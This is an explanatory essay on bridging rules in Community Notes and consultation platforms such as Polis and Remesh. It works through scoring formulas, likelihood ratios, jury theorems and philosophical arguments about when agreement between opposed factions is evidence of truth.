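# Whether agreement across rival factions tracks truth or only what both sides find acceptable

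## What a bridging rule measures

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social media platform X. Users write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate these notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note beneath the post only when people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. A rule that requires such agreement is called a bridging rule. Majority rule, by contrast, depends only on the share of all raters who endorse an item.

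Suppose a politician posts a photograph of a packed square and says it shows yesterday's rally. A contributor adds a note saying the picture comes from a 2019 concert, with a link to the newspaper that printed it. Raters on the left and on the right press "helpful", and the note goes up. The note may well be true, but the ratings would look the same if it were only a statement that neither side had any reason to mind.

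*The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, traces how platforms other than X adopted bridging rules. YouTube piloted a feature similar to X's in June 2024, Meta launched its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in April 2025, and TikTok followed a few months later with Footnotes. Public consultation platforms also use bridging rules. The best known are Polis, which informed Taiwan's policy on ridesharing, and Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding.

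### True, helpful and palatable

People who discuss these systems tend to confuse three properties of a note. A note is true if what it states is correct. It is helpful if it leaves readers with a better understanding of the post. It is palatable to a faction if the faction's members can accept it, whether or not it is true. A faction here is a group whose members' judgments tend to agree with each other and disagree with another group's. The example of the photograph of the square shows that these three properties are distinct.

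A note that gives the length of the square in metres could be true and inoffensive but unhelpful. A note that gives the wrong year for the concert, 2018, is false, but it still corrects readers' belief that the crowd gathered yesterday. A note that gives the right year and adds a remark about the politician's lifelong dishonesty is true and helpful, but his supporters will rate it down. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) foresaw this case in *Birdwatch*, the paper in which Twitter staff described the system under its original name. They noted that a reader may find a note combative and take that as a cue to disregard the information in it. Softer wording would make some of these notes acceptable to the supporters, but not those whose plain content they dislike.

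A bridging rule gives no protection against a mistake that both factions make, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a note claims that the square holds at most 20,000 people. Everyone in the city has heard this figure, but nobody has measured it, and it is wrong. Left and right both accept the note. Wojcik and colleagues shared this worry, writing that weakly sourced notes can appeal to people by invoking ideas they take for granted.

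A bridging rule starts from ratings, each recording one person's opinion of how helpful a note is. That opinion depends on both the note's truth and how palatable the person finds it, in proportions nobody observes. The rule then measures how approval is spread across factions. Designers have found several ways to quantify that spread.

### Rules for groups known in advance

Remesh uses the simplest. The organisers say beforehand which groups matter, and the platform works out what fraction of each group approves a statement. The statement's score is the lowest of those fractions:

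score = min(a₁, a₂, …)

where a₁ is the approval rate in the first group, a₂ the rate in the second, and so on. Polis multiplies the rates instead:

score = a₁ × a₂ × …

It also finds the groups itself. It fills in the votes that participants did not cast, places participants on a plane so that people who voted alike are close together, and sorts them into clusters.

Both rules penalize one-sided approval, since a statement scores zero if nobody in one of the groups approves it. But they differ in what counts as an even spread. *The Structure of Bridging*, a mathematical study by Blair, de Raaij, the social choice theorist Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, shows this with small examples. In each row below, 60 out of 100 people approve a statement.

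| Group sizes | Approvers in each group | Remesh (lowest rate) | Polis (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 42 and 18 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 70 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Majority rule gives 0.60 in every row. Of the first two rows, Remesh gives the higher score to the one where both groups approve at the same rate, while Polis gives it to the one where both groups have the same number of approvers. The last two rows differ only in that the 40 disapprovers all belong to the large group in the second row and are split equally between the groups in the third. Polis scores the statement higher when the disapprovers are all in one group, and Remesh scores it higher when they are split equally.

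Blair and colleagues also describe a family of scores that runs from majority rule to the Remesh rule. For two groups that make up shares w and 1 − w of the population, the score is

(w·a₁ᵖ + (1 − w)·a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the share of all people who approve. As p falls, the less enthusiastic group counts for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only that group counts. So bridging is a matter of degree, and someone has to choose p. Their main objection to Polis and Remesh is that both rely on a single division of the population. To score a statement, they would instead use every other statement in the conversation to split the participants into those who approve it and those who do not, then average the score over all these splits.

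These platforms mostly handle proposals and demands. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. It produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. The organisers want demands that both sides accept, and the lowest approval rate measures that directly, without any need to ask whether a demand is true. Community Notes applies the same idea to notes that can be true or false, such as a note about a photograph.

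### The Community Notes model

X does not sort its raters into groups by asking for their politics. It infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings themselves, which it codes as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The model that Wojcik and colleagues published predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ, the global mean, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
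- i_u, the rater intercept, is the leniency of this rater. Some people approve of nearly everything.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and of the note, each a single positive or negative number. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ it lowers it.
- i_n, the note intercept, is whatever approval remains once leniency and viewpoint have had their share. X uses this number as the note's score.

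A computer searches for the values that best fit the ratings people gave. It isn't told what left and right are, but raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar factors, and in practice the resulting axis looks much like left against right. The sign of a rater's factor shows which side of zero they are on, but zero is not necessarily neutral. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings alone cannot identify a neutral point.

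An example with four raters and two notes shows how the model works. Ann, Ben and Cara are on the left, with a viewpoint factor of −1, and Dev is on the right, with +1.

| Rater | Viewpoint factor | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | +1 | 0 | 1 |

Both notes have three approvals out of four and an average rating of 0.75, so a rule that only counts approvals scores them the same. If the global mean is 0.25 and all four raters are of ordinary leniency, with intercepts of zero, the best fit for note A is a factor of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.25. The prediction is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1 for the left-wing raters and 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0 for Dev, which matches their actual ratings. For note B, the best fit is a factor of about 0.17 and an intercept of about 0.58. This predicts 0.67 on the left, the average of Ann, Ben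 and Cara's ratings, and 1 on the right.

X's threshold for showing a note is an intercept of at least 0.40. Note B clears it and note A does not.

When the factors on the two sides are equal in size, the global mean plus the note intercept is halfway between the average rating on the left and the average rating on the right. For note A that is halfway between 1 and 0, and for note B halfway between 0.67 and 1. Each side counts equally, however many of its members rate the note. With two raters on each side, the intercept would have followed the plain average. So the model departs from plain averaging when more of a note's raters come from one side than the other. That must happen often, since contributors choose what they rate, and Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which contributors tended to choose notes from the other political camp.

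Suppose now that Dev never turns up. Note A has three approvals from the left and nothing else, and the data cannot say whether it is a good note or a left-wing one, because a high intercept and a strongly left-wing factor explain the ratings equally well. The designers settled the matter with a penalty. The fitting procedure minimises the squared errors plus

0.15 × (the sum of all squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (the sum of all squared factors)

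The procedure penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it explains what it can by viewpoint first. In this example, the solution with the smallest penalty assigns about five sixths of the approval above the global mean to the factor and one sixth to the intercept. Even a thousand approvals from raters like Ann would leave note A at about 0.12. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the platform than about showing every good one.

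The same penalty has a side effect that matters for reading the results. It pulls every intercept towards zero, and it pulls hardest on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out that each note in effect starts life with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with k real ratings therefore needs an average, after the corrections for leniency and viewpoint, of at least

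0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

With four ratings, the threshold is 1.30, so note B's 0.58 falls short. If the same pattern of approval continued, note B would pass at about 20 ratings, while note A would never pass.

### From score to published note

The production system adds thresholds and filters to this formula. The original design sorted notes into three classes: "currently rated helpful" at 0.40 or more, "currently rated not helpful" at −0.08 or less, and "needs more ratings" in between. It ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. After fitting the model once, it removed every rater whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, applied a similar test to people who had written poorly received notes, and then scored everything again. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. They were meant to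 keep careless and malicious people from influencing the outcome, but because raters were tested on agreement with the model's provisional verdicts, someone who was often right against the consensus would also have been removed.

As of 2026 a note must also have a viewpoint factor strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so Note A, at exactly −0.5, would fail here as well. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists the other parts of the pipeline: separate models for topics and for groups of users, a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings, and filters based on the reasons raters tick to explain their ratings. Each of these models still represents viewpoint by a single number. Since late 2025 a newer model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after an initial pass by the main model. A note that passes waits briefly in a preview state before the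 public sees it. Its status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note's creation.

X also filters notes by their verdict, regardless of ratings. Contributors can mark a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and X displays only notes of the first kind. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify in early 2026 and found 2,981 notes confirming such posts, none of which could be displayed. The data may therefore contain cross-faction agreement that a post is accurate, but readers never see it.

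About 9% of notes on X are published, and Meta has reported 6% for its own system. An unpublished note is weak evidence that the factions disagreed, and even weaker evidence that the note was wrong, because many notes receive too few ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt the main model and looked at 529,847 notes that had passed all its tests except the required score of 0.40. A third of them, 178,783, would have reached that score with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the notes in that third that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no further countable ratings after their first day.

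### What the designers want from it

Konya and colleagues write that bridging generally aims to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". They add that designers usually turn this aim into "diverse approval", ranking items by how well they do among people one would expect to disagree. Neither formulation includes accuracy. The omission makes sense because the aim covers peace talks and news feeds as well as fact-checks, and a statement can help two camps trust each other a little more without containing any factual claim.

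The companies describe their systems in similar terms. X tells users that a note will appear if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it does not think it should be an arbiter of truth and prefers to surface information that people find helpful. The journalism institute Poynter (2025) was blunter, writing that the system contains no measure of accuracy and that the only test of success is whether people with varied perspectives called a note helpful.

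Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that a broad range of people perceive as helpful and that are also "objectively informative". The ratings measure the first goal. To test the second, they ran a survey experiment in which some Twitter users saw a post alone and others saw it with a note that the algorithm had scored highly. Those who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence that the notes change minds on both sides. But "informative" here means that readers moved away from a post that contributors had flagged as potentially misleading, so a persuasive false note on an accurate post would score just as well. Inferring that helpful notes are accurate requires assuming that the contributors were right, and Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes are "not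 guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

Accuracy can enter the system only when a rater decides how to rate a note. A rater who follows the link and finds that the newspaper says nothing about a concert can mark the note down, and raters do seem to reward sourcing. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Solovev and Pröllochs in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times as high for notes with an external link, while notes that linked to strongly biased outlets of either side did worse. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Raters who cared whether those notes were right deserve the credit, because the formula would have reflected a shared mistake, or a shared indifference to accuracy, in the same way.

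## When agreement between opponents is evidence of truth

Suppose the politician with the packed square is on the right. His opponents would enjoy a note that exposes him, so their approval means little. His supporters would rather the note were wrong. If they press "helpful" anyway, the likeliest reason is that they followed the link and saw that the photograph does come from a concert. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

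1. Each faction is more likely to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false.
2. The factions' biases point in opposite directions, so a claim that tempts one side puts the other on guard.
3. Their errors are otherwise independent.
4. So when both factions endorse a claim, its truth is the best explanation.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, a paper on agreement among scientists, Miller discusses a test proposed by the epistemologist Alvin Goldman. A second person's agreement adds support for a claim only to the extent that this person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's disciples fail the test because they repeat whatever he tells them, so even a thousand of them add no support beyond the guru's own word.

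### What each side's endorsement is worth

A likelihood ratio quantifies Goldman's test. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 5 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by five, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that for notes that flatter the left, like the one about the photograph, the left endorses 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones, while the right endorses 50% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If the two sides err independently, the probability that both endorse a note is the product of their separate probabilities. The last column shows the probability that a note is true given the evidence, if that probability started at 50%.

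| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the note is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left endorses | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Right endorses | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 83% |
| Both endorse | 0.45 | 0.07 | 6.4 | 87% |
| Not both | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 37% |

Almost all the evidence comes from the right, the side that would prefer the note to be false. For a note that embarrasses a left-wing politician, the figures would swap. A designer often can't tell in advance which side a note will please, but because the biases are opposed, requiring both sides to endorse it always includes the reluctant side. If notes flattered both factions, and each endorsed 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones, a true note would be only 1.7 times as likely as a false one to win both endorsements.

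If the two sides don't both endorse a note, that is weak evidence that the note is false, because it can happen in very different ways. If both sides reject the note, the ratio is 0.19, which is fairly strong evidence that it is false. If only the left endorses it, the ratio is 0.71. If only the right does, the ratio is 1.7, so the note is more likely to be true than before anyone rated it. A reader who sees no note can't tell which of these happened. Notes that fail for lack of ratings weaken the evidence further. If half of all notes, true and false alike, never collected enough ratings, the ratio for an unpublished note would rise from 0.59 to 0.80.

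Precision, the share of published notes that are accurate, depends on both the ratio and the share of proposed notes that are accurate. With a ratio of 6.4, 96% of published notes will be accurate if four in five proposed notes are, but only 62% if one in five is. So high precision does not by itself show that cross-faction agreement filters well, because most of the proposed notes may already have been accurate.

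### When the truth is less palatable than the falsehood

The premise that each faction favours true claims over false ones can fail. Suppose both parties have promised never to cut pensions, and contributors write 200 notes about the pension fund. A hundred are true and report that the money will run out under either party's plan. The other hundred are false and reassuring. Each faction endorses 30% of the true notes and 60% of the false ones. If they judge independently, both endorse 9 true notes and 36 false ones, so 80% of the notes published under a bridging rule are false. The likelihood ratio for joint endorsement is 0.25, so agreement is evidence that a note is false.

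Each faction alone has a ratio of 0.5 here, and requiring both to agree squares it to 0.25. This happens whenever both sides find the truth harder to accept than the falsehood, even if nobody lies or colludes. Recruiting more raters with the same attitudes would only make the pattern more reliable.

People who usually disagree may still share a bias about a particular note. Left and right might both welcome a false note that makes their country look better than a rival country, and their disagreement over taxes and immigration would not protect against that error.

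### Errors that both sides share

Independence needs a careful definition, because in one sense the factions' verdicts should not be independent at all. With the figures in the table and even odds that a note is true, the right endorses 30% of all notes but 32.5% of those that the left endorses, since those are more often true. This correlation is harmless, because it runs entirely through the truth. What the argument requires is conditional independence. Once we know whether the note is true, the left's verdict must tell us nothing more about the right's:

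P(right endorses | left endorses, note true) = P(right endorses | note true)

The same must hold for false notes.

People can violate this condition without talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who are more inclined to see the good in a defendant on sunny days. The weather is a common cause of their votes, so even if we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day was sunny and therefore that the next juror will acquit too.

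Suppose now that in 20% of cases some common cause leads both factions to endorse a note whether or not it is true. It might be a familiar "fact" that nobody has checked, or a tone that everybody likes. In the other 80% they behave as in the table. The probability of joint endorsement becomes

- if the note is true: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56
- if the note is false: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.256

The likelihood ratio falls from 6.4 to 2.2, so a note that started at even odds reaches a probability of 69% instead of 87%. The right's endorsement alone would now have a ratio of 2.1, so the left's endorsement adds almost nothing. Even a common cause that operated in only 5% of cases would lower the joint ratio to 4.1.

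More careful raters could not fully fix this. Even if both factions judged perfectly in the remaining 80% of cases, they would still both endorse a fifth of all false notes, so the ratio could not exceed 1/0.2 = 5. That is lower than the 6.4 that two quite unreliable factions achieve when their errors are independent.

### What larger numbers can and cannot do

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each member independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, with the probability approaching certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about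 98% of the time in a group of 101.

Real voters are rarely independent in this way. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors usually respond to the same body of evidence, which may be misleading. Similarly, people who rate a note all see the same post and note, and those who check anything may well start with the same link. If the newspaper got the year of the concert wrong, conscientious raters on both sides will get it wrong too.

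In theory, one could restore independence by holding all the common causes fixed and asking how people vote given exactly this evidence, this weather and so on. But then the competence assumption fails, because when a convincing witness is lying, most jurors will be wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, since the more circumstances one holds fixed to secure independence, the less plausible it is that people do better than chance in all of them.

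Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove a corrected theorem. It allows people's chance of being right to vary between situations, and to fall below one half in some, so long as it lies above one half by any given amount at least as often as it lies below by the same amount. A chance of 60%, for example, must be at least as common as a chance of 40%. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

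Suppose the available evidence points the right way on 80% of questions and the wrong way on the other 20%. Each rater has a 60% chance of being right when the evidence points the right way and a 40% chance when it doesn't. Across all questions, a single rater is right 56% of the time and a majority of 101 raters is right 79% of the time. Adding more raters can't raise that above 80%. On the misleading questions, the majority has about a 2% chance of being right, compared with 40% for a single rater.

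The result also covers numerical questions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a version for groups that take the median of their members' estimates. Their example is an agricultural fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the median guess was off by 0.75%. The visitors could all see the ox, but if they had been guessing how many people fit in the politician's square, after hearing the same wrong figure all their lives, more guesses would not have brought the median closer to the truth.

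Agreement between opposed factions can be better evidence than agreement within one, because many causes of shared error affect only one side. Suppose partisan news fools each faction about one false claim in five, and each faction has so many raters that individual errors cancel out. The left alone will then endorse 20% of false claims, however many people it recruits. If the claims that fool the left are unrelated to those that fool the right, the two sides will jointly endorse only 4%. If the claims that fool one side always make the other suspicious, they will jointly endorse none. But if the same claims fool both sides, they will jointly endorse 20%, so requiring the second faction's agreement doesn't screen out any more false claims.

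### Other explanations for a consensus

The step from agreement to truth is an inference to the best explanation, and it fails if something else explains the agreement as well or better. Miller builds his account of scientific consensus on this idea, asking when shared knowledge best explains an agreement. He also describes two rival explanations that matter a great deal for bridging.

Different biases can lead to the same falsehood. Most peptic ulcers come from a bacterium, but from the mid-1950s doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused them. Barry Marshall swallowed the bacterium in 1984 to make the case for the bacterial theory. Miller finds several unconnected reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a definitive refutation of the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the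 stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. A survey of the medical world would have found people with quite different motives all giving the same wrong answer.

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that such coincidences are too improbable to worry about. If many different biases each have only some chance of producing a belief, he reasoned, the chance that all of them do so is tiny. On his view, knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if nobody coerced it, the group is large, and no subgroup shares a bias or interest that could account for its agreement. Bridging rules are similarly meant to find agreement that no single political bias can explain.

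Miller, drawing on work by Miriam Solomon, gives two replies. First, groups that hold views on many subjects will almost certainly agree on a few of them. Second, the tiny probability applies only to unanimity. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing something, the chance that all 100 believe it is below 1%, but the chance that at least 90 do is 99%. Both replies apply to Community Notes, which does not require unanimity and draws from a large number of notes. With the figures in the table, both sides would endorse 70 out of every 1,000 false notes even without a common cause.

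Miller's later survey of the field, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, gives a blunter example. Leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines, yet they all reject homosexuality, and he thinks this agreement does not make their view more credible. His example concerns a moral question, but factions can agree on a factual claim by the same kind of accident.

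The other rival explanation is that people agree for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. Miller calls this a non-cognitive consensus, and he takes his main example from the philosopher John Beatty's paper *Masking Disagreement among Experts*. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a consensus statement in which leading geneticists hid their substantial disagreement about how much radiation was safe. According to Beatty, they did this because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and because they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post about the paper, quotes Beatty's comparison with parents who set aside their differences over child-rearing to give their children a single message.

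Those motives would have been just as strong whatever the safe dose was, so the panel's unanimity had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It gave outsiders no extra reason to believe the recommended limit. The limit could still have been right, and the geneticists may have had good evidence for it. As Miller stresses, a consensus that does not come from knowledge can still be true.

People who rate notes vote separately, so they cannot negotiate a joint statement as the geneticists did. But they may still approve of a note for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as because it is courteous or might calm an ugly argument. Community Notes also originally filtered out raters who departed from the provisional verdicts, which gave anyone who wanted to keep their influence a reason to rate as they expected others to.

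### Which conditions a bridging rule checks

Miller proposes that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the people who agree share evidential standards, rely on varied lines of evidence and are socially diverse. All three conditions are matters of degree, and a bridging rule only partly tests for social diversity and does not test for the other two.

People share evidential standards when they agree on what their words mean and on what counts as evidence. Without such standards, they may agree only on the wording. Miller cites the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where, on one analysis, delegates could all accept the final document because terms such as "family planning" remained open to different readings. He also accepts Steve Fuller's distinction between a group that reaches a conclusion by common standards and a collection of individuals who happen to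 give the same answer for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example of such a collection is an opinion poll. Ratings look a lot like a poll, since one person may rate a note "helpful" because the source is good and another because the wording is fair, and they may even disagree about what the note claims.

Raters who discussed a note first could settle what it meant and point out each other's mistakes, which is why Miller rejects the view that only separately formed opinions carry weight. But discussion would also give them new shared causes of error.

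Varied lines of evidence protect against faults in any one method. If a pattern appears under several kinds of microscope, it probably isn't an artefact of one instrument. Animal experiments and studies of human populations could play the same role for a claim about toxic chemicals. However, a bridging rule counts people, and the number of people who agree is a poor proxy for the number of methods supporting a claim. If a left-wing and a right-wing rater both rely on the same newspaper link, their two endorsements rest on one line of evidence. Raters tick reasons for their ratings, but these don't show what they checked.

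Diversity among the people who agree matters even when the evidence looks varied and strong. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study that were all funded by tobacco companies. The agreement would be more convincing if it included researchers without ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers. Requiring endorsements from opposed political factions is a similar check. It protects well against biases that follow the political divide, such as the wish to see a rival embarrassed, but does nothing about an interest that left-wing and right-wing raters share.

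Under the rule, political opposition between two people is inferred from other occasions. Their viewpoint factors show that they usually disagree, but the argument that their agreement is evidence of truth requires their biases to be opposed on the note in question.

### Hudson's case against convergence

Everything so far assumes that agreement between independent parties can be evidence in principle. Hudson (2026) denies this in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, concluding that there is "no epistemic advantage" in reaching the same result by different routes, whether experiments, witnesses or voters.

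Hudson objects that arguments from conditional independence make confirmation too easy. Suppose a scientist runs an experiment that is slightly better than chance and repeats it a minute later. According to Hudson, the two runs are independent once we assume that the hypothesis is true, so the second run adds support, and so does a third. By repeating the experiment with trivial changes, she could push the hypothesis as close as she liked to the highest probability it can have. But scientists do not get strong support that easily, and the diversity that was supposed to matter plays no part in this reasoning.

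The weak step is the claim that the runs are independent. If a thermometer reads three degrees too high and the true temperature is 20 degrees, the first reading will be 23 and the second will almost certainly be 23 as well. The readings are not independent even given the true temperature, because the same fault produces both. Asking the same faction twice has the same defect, while asking its opponents is like using a different thermometer. Hudson suggests that shared causes may be the source of the trouble, and that one should therefore compare procedures with little in common. He replies that once we take common causes into account, we can't assume that people are better than chance, and large groups can turn out less reliable than individuals. He is right, as the 101 raters with misleading evidence showed, but this limits how much agreement can prove without making it worthless.

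Hudson also criticizes a famous line by the biologist Richard Levins, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." It comes from *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966), which advised biologists to study a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a core biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, those results probably do not depend on any one of the simplifications.

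To show that people can reach the same false conclusion by different routes, Hudson imagines interviewing three people in the sixteenth century who believe that the sun goes round the Earth. One believes it because the Church teaches it. Another has read Copernicus and finds his arguments unconvincing. The third cares nothing for the Church and has never read Copernicus, but admires the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Hudson considers two objections. The first is that these routes were unreliable, and he answers that each was a sensible way of forming beliefs at the time. The second is that the Church's dominance was a common cause of the agreement. He answers that people could resist that pressure, and that if such a background influence discredits their agreement, then the prestige of modern science would equally discredit agreement today that the Earth goes round the sun.

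A defender of convergence can point to a common cause that Hudson's replies don't address, which is that all three people had watched the sun cross the sky and none had felt the Earth move. The corrected jury theorem allows for misleading evidence of this kind. Hudson is right that people can reach the same falsehood by independent routes, but such cases don't refute an argument about probabilities. In the first worked example, both factions endorse 7% of false notes, and their agreement still multiplies the odds that a note is true by more than six.

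Levins may not have made the claim that Hudson attacks. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, a discussion of his work, holds that he never offered a method for guaranteeing true results. It also connects his slogan to old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should look for the truth where independent lies intersect. That advice resembles the reasoning behind bridging. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* likewise defends comparing models as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

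Hudson also discusses a case from the philosopher Wesley Salmon that shows a weakness in ratings. Several witnesses to a crime independently report the same licence plate on a cab. Even if each witness is unreliable, the match is impressive, because a plate with six letters or digits has more than two billion possible values and guesses would almost never coincide. Hudson answers that the driver might have a trick plate that shows everyone a false number. The defender should accept this, since a trick plate is one more common cause, and add that most cabs don't have one.

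Agreement between raters lacks most of what makes the witnesses' agreement convincing. A rater picks one of three answers about a note somebody else has written, rather than reporting what happened. Two people can easily pick the same answer by chance or because they share a taste. It would be much closer to Salmon's case if a left-wing and a right-wing contributor had each traced the photograph to the same concert in 2019 before seeing the other's note. Their agreement would be hard to explain unless they were right or had both relied on the same bad source.

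Hudson would rather use different methods to establish different facts and see whether the facts fit together. Galileo undermined the Earth-centred system this way when his telescope showed moons circling Jupiter and phases of Venus that the system could hardly explain. A rater could compare the weather in the photograph with yesterday's and search for copies uploaded before the rally. Such checks could expose a false note that both factions liked, and a rater who carries them out also makes the argument from agreement stronger. But the model would give that rater's "helpful" no more weight than one from someone who only liked the tone.

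## Whose centre and which divisions the rule uses

The examples so far placed left-wing raters at −1 and right-wing raters at +1, and assumed that the neutral point was halfway between them. In practice, X has to infer the neutral point from the ratings. It also has to decide which of a society's many disagreements the axis represents. Both choices affect which notes readers see.

### One table of ratings, two rankings

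Gamba and colleagues work with a stripped-down version of X's formula:

rating = quality + (rater's ideology × note's leaning)

A note's quality is the rating it would get from a neutral person, whose ideology is zero. It reflects truth only to the extent that neutral people give accurate notes higher ratings. As in X's model, the rating rises when the rater and the note lean the same way and falls when they lean opposite ways. The ratings in this model are underlying scores, so they can be negative or larger than 1.

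In their example, note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1). Note B is worse, with a quality of 0.6, and leans right (+1). Three people rate both notes: one slightly left of centre, one neutral and one far to the right.

| Rater's ideology | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 2.60 |

Now suppose we subtract 1 from every rater's ideology, which puts the raters at −1.5, −1 and 1, and compensate by adding each note's leaning to its quality. Note A's quality drops to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and note B's rises to 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. All six ratings stay the same. For instance, the person on the right still gives note A −0.2 + (1 × −1) = −1.2. But note B now has a much higher quality than note A.

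In the first description, the pool consists of a moderate left-winger, a neutral person and someone on the far right. In the second, the same people are two left-wingers and a moderate right-winger. The new quality scores are the ratings that a person at 1 on the original scale would have given. Anyone who knew which person, if any, was neutral could tell which description was right, but the table of ratings doesn't contain that information.

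A shift of 1 is far larger than necessary to reverse the order. The two notes tie at 0.1, and note B wins at anything above that. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order without changing any rating. Ratings alone can therefore settle the order only of notes that lean equally far in the same direction. Gamba and colleagues find five kinds of adjustment that leave every rating unchanged, such as stretching the scale for raters while shrinking it for notes, and prove that, of these, only a shift of the raters changes the order.

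So no method using ratings alone can recover true quality in every case. Any such method receives the same table in both stories and returns the same ranking, which is wrong in one of them. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because the same shift works for a million people as well as for three.

### Where the algorithm puts the middle

X's fitting procedure still returns a single answer, because its penalty on large numbers breaks the tie. The penalty on raters' viewpoint factors draws the zero point towards the average rater, because the factors are smallest overall when zero is there. The penalty on notes' quality scores works against this move, because moving the zero point raises the score of every note that leans one way and lowers the score of every note that leans the other way, which makes the scores larger in magnitude overall.

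Gamba and colleagues prove that the procedure settles on an anchor, the viewpoint it treats as neutral, at

anchor = s × average ideology of the raters

where s is a fraction between 0 and 1. Its size depends on the relative weights of the penalties, the number of notes per rater and how widely raters and notes are spread. The algorithm recovers the true ranking for every possible set of notes only if the average rater is neutral.

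The three raters in the example have an average ideology of 0.5. With equal penalties, the formula puts the anchor at about 0.26, and the ranking is wrong:

| Viewpoint treated as neutral | Score of note A | Score of note B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (truly neutral) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.26 (the algorithm) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 (the average rater) | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 1 (the shift shown above) | −0.20 | 1.60 |

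The scores in the third row are plain averages of the three ratings, which a rule with no correction for viewpoint would use. The algorithm improves on averaging, but in this example it removes only a little under half of the pool's slant.

This also weakens the protection that X's model seemed to give in the example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev. That example fixed three raters at −1 and Dev at +1, an average of −0.5. If the model had to infer the factors and its zero point moved halfway to that average, the left-wing raters would be at −0.75 and Dev at 1.25. Ignoring the shrinkage from the penalty, the intercept of note A, which only the left liked, would rise from 0.25 to about 0.38, just below X's threshold of 0.40.

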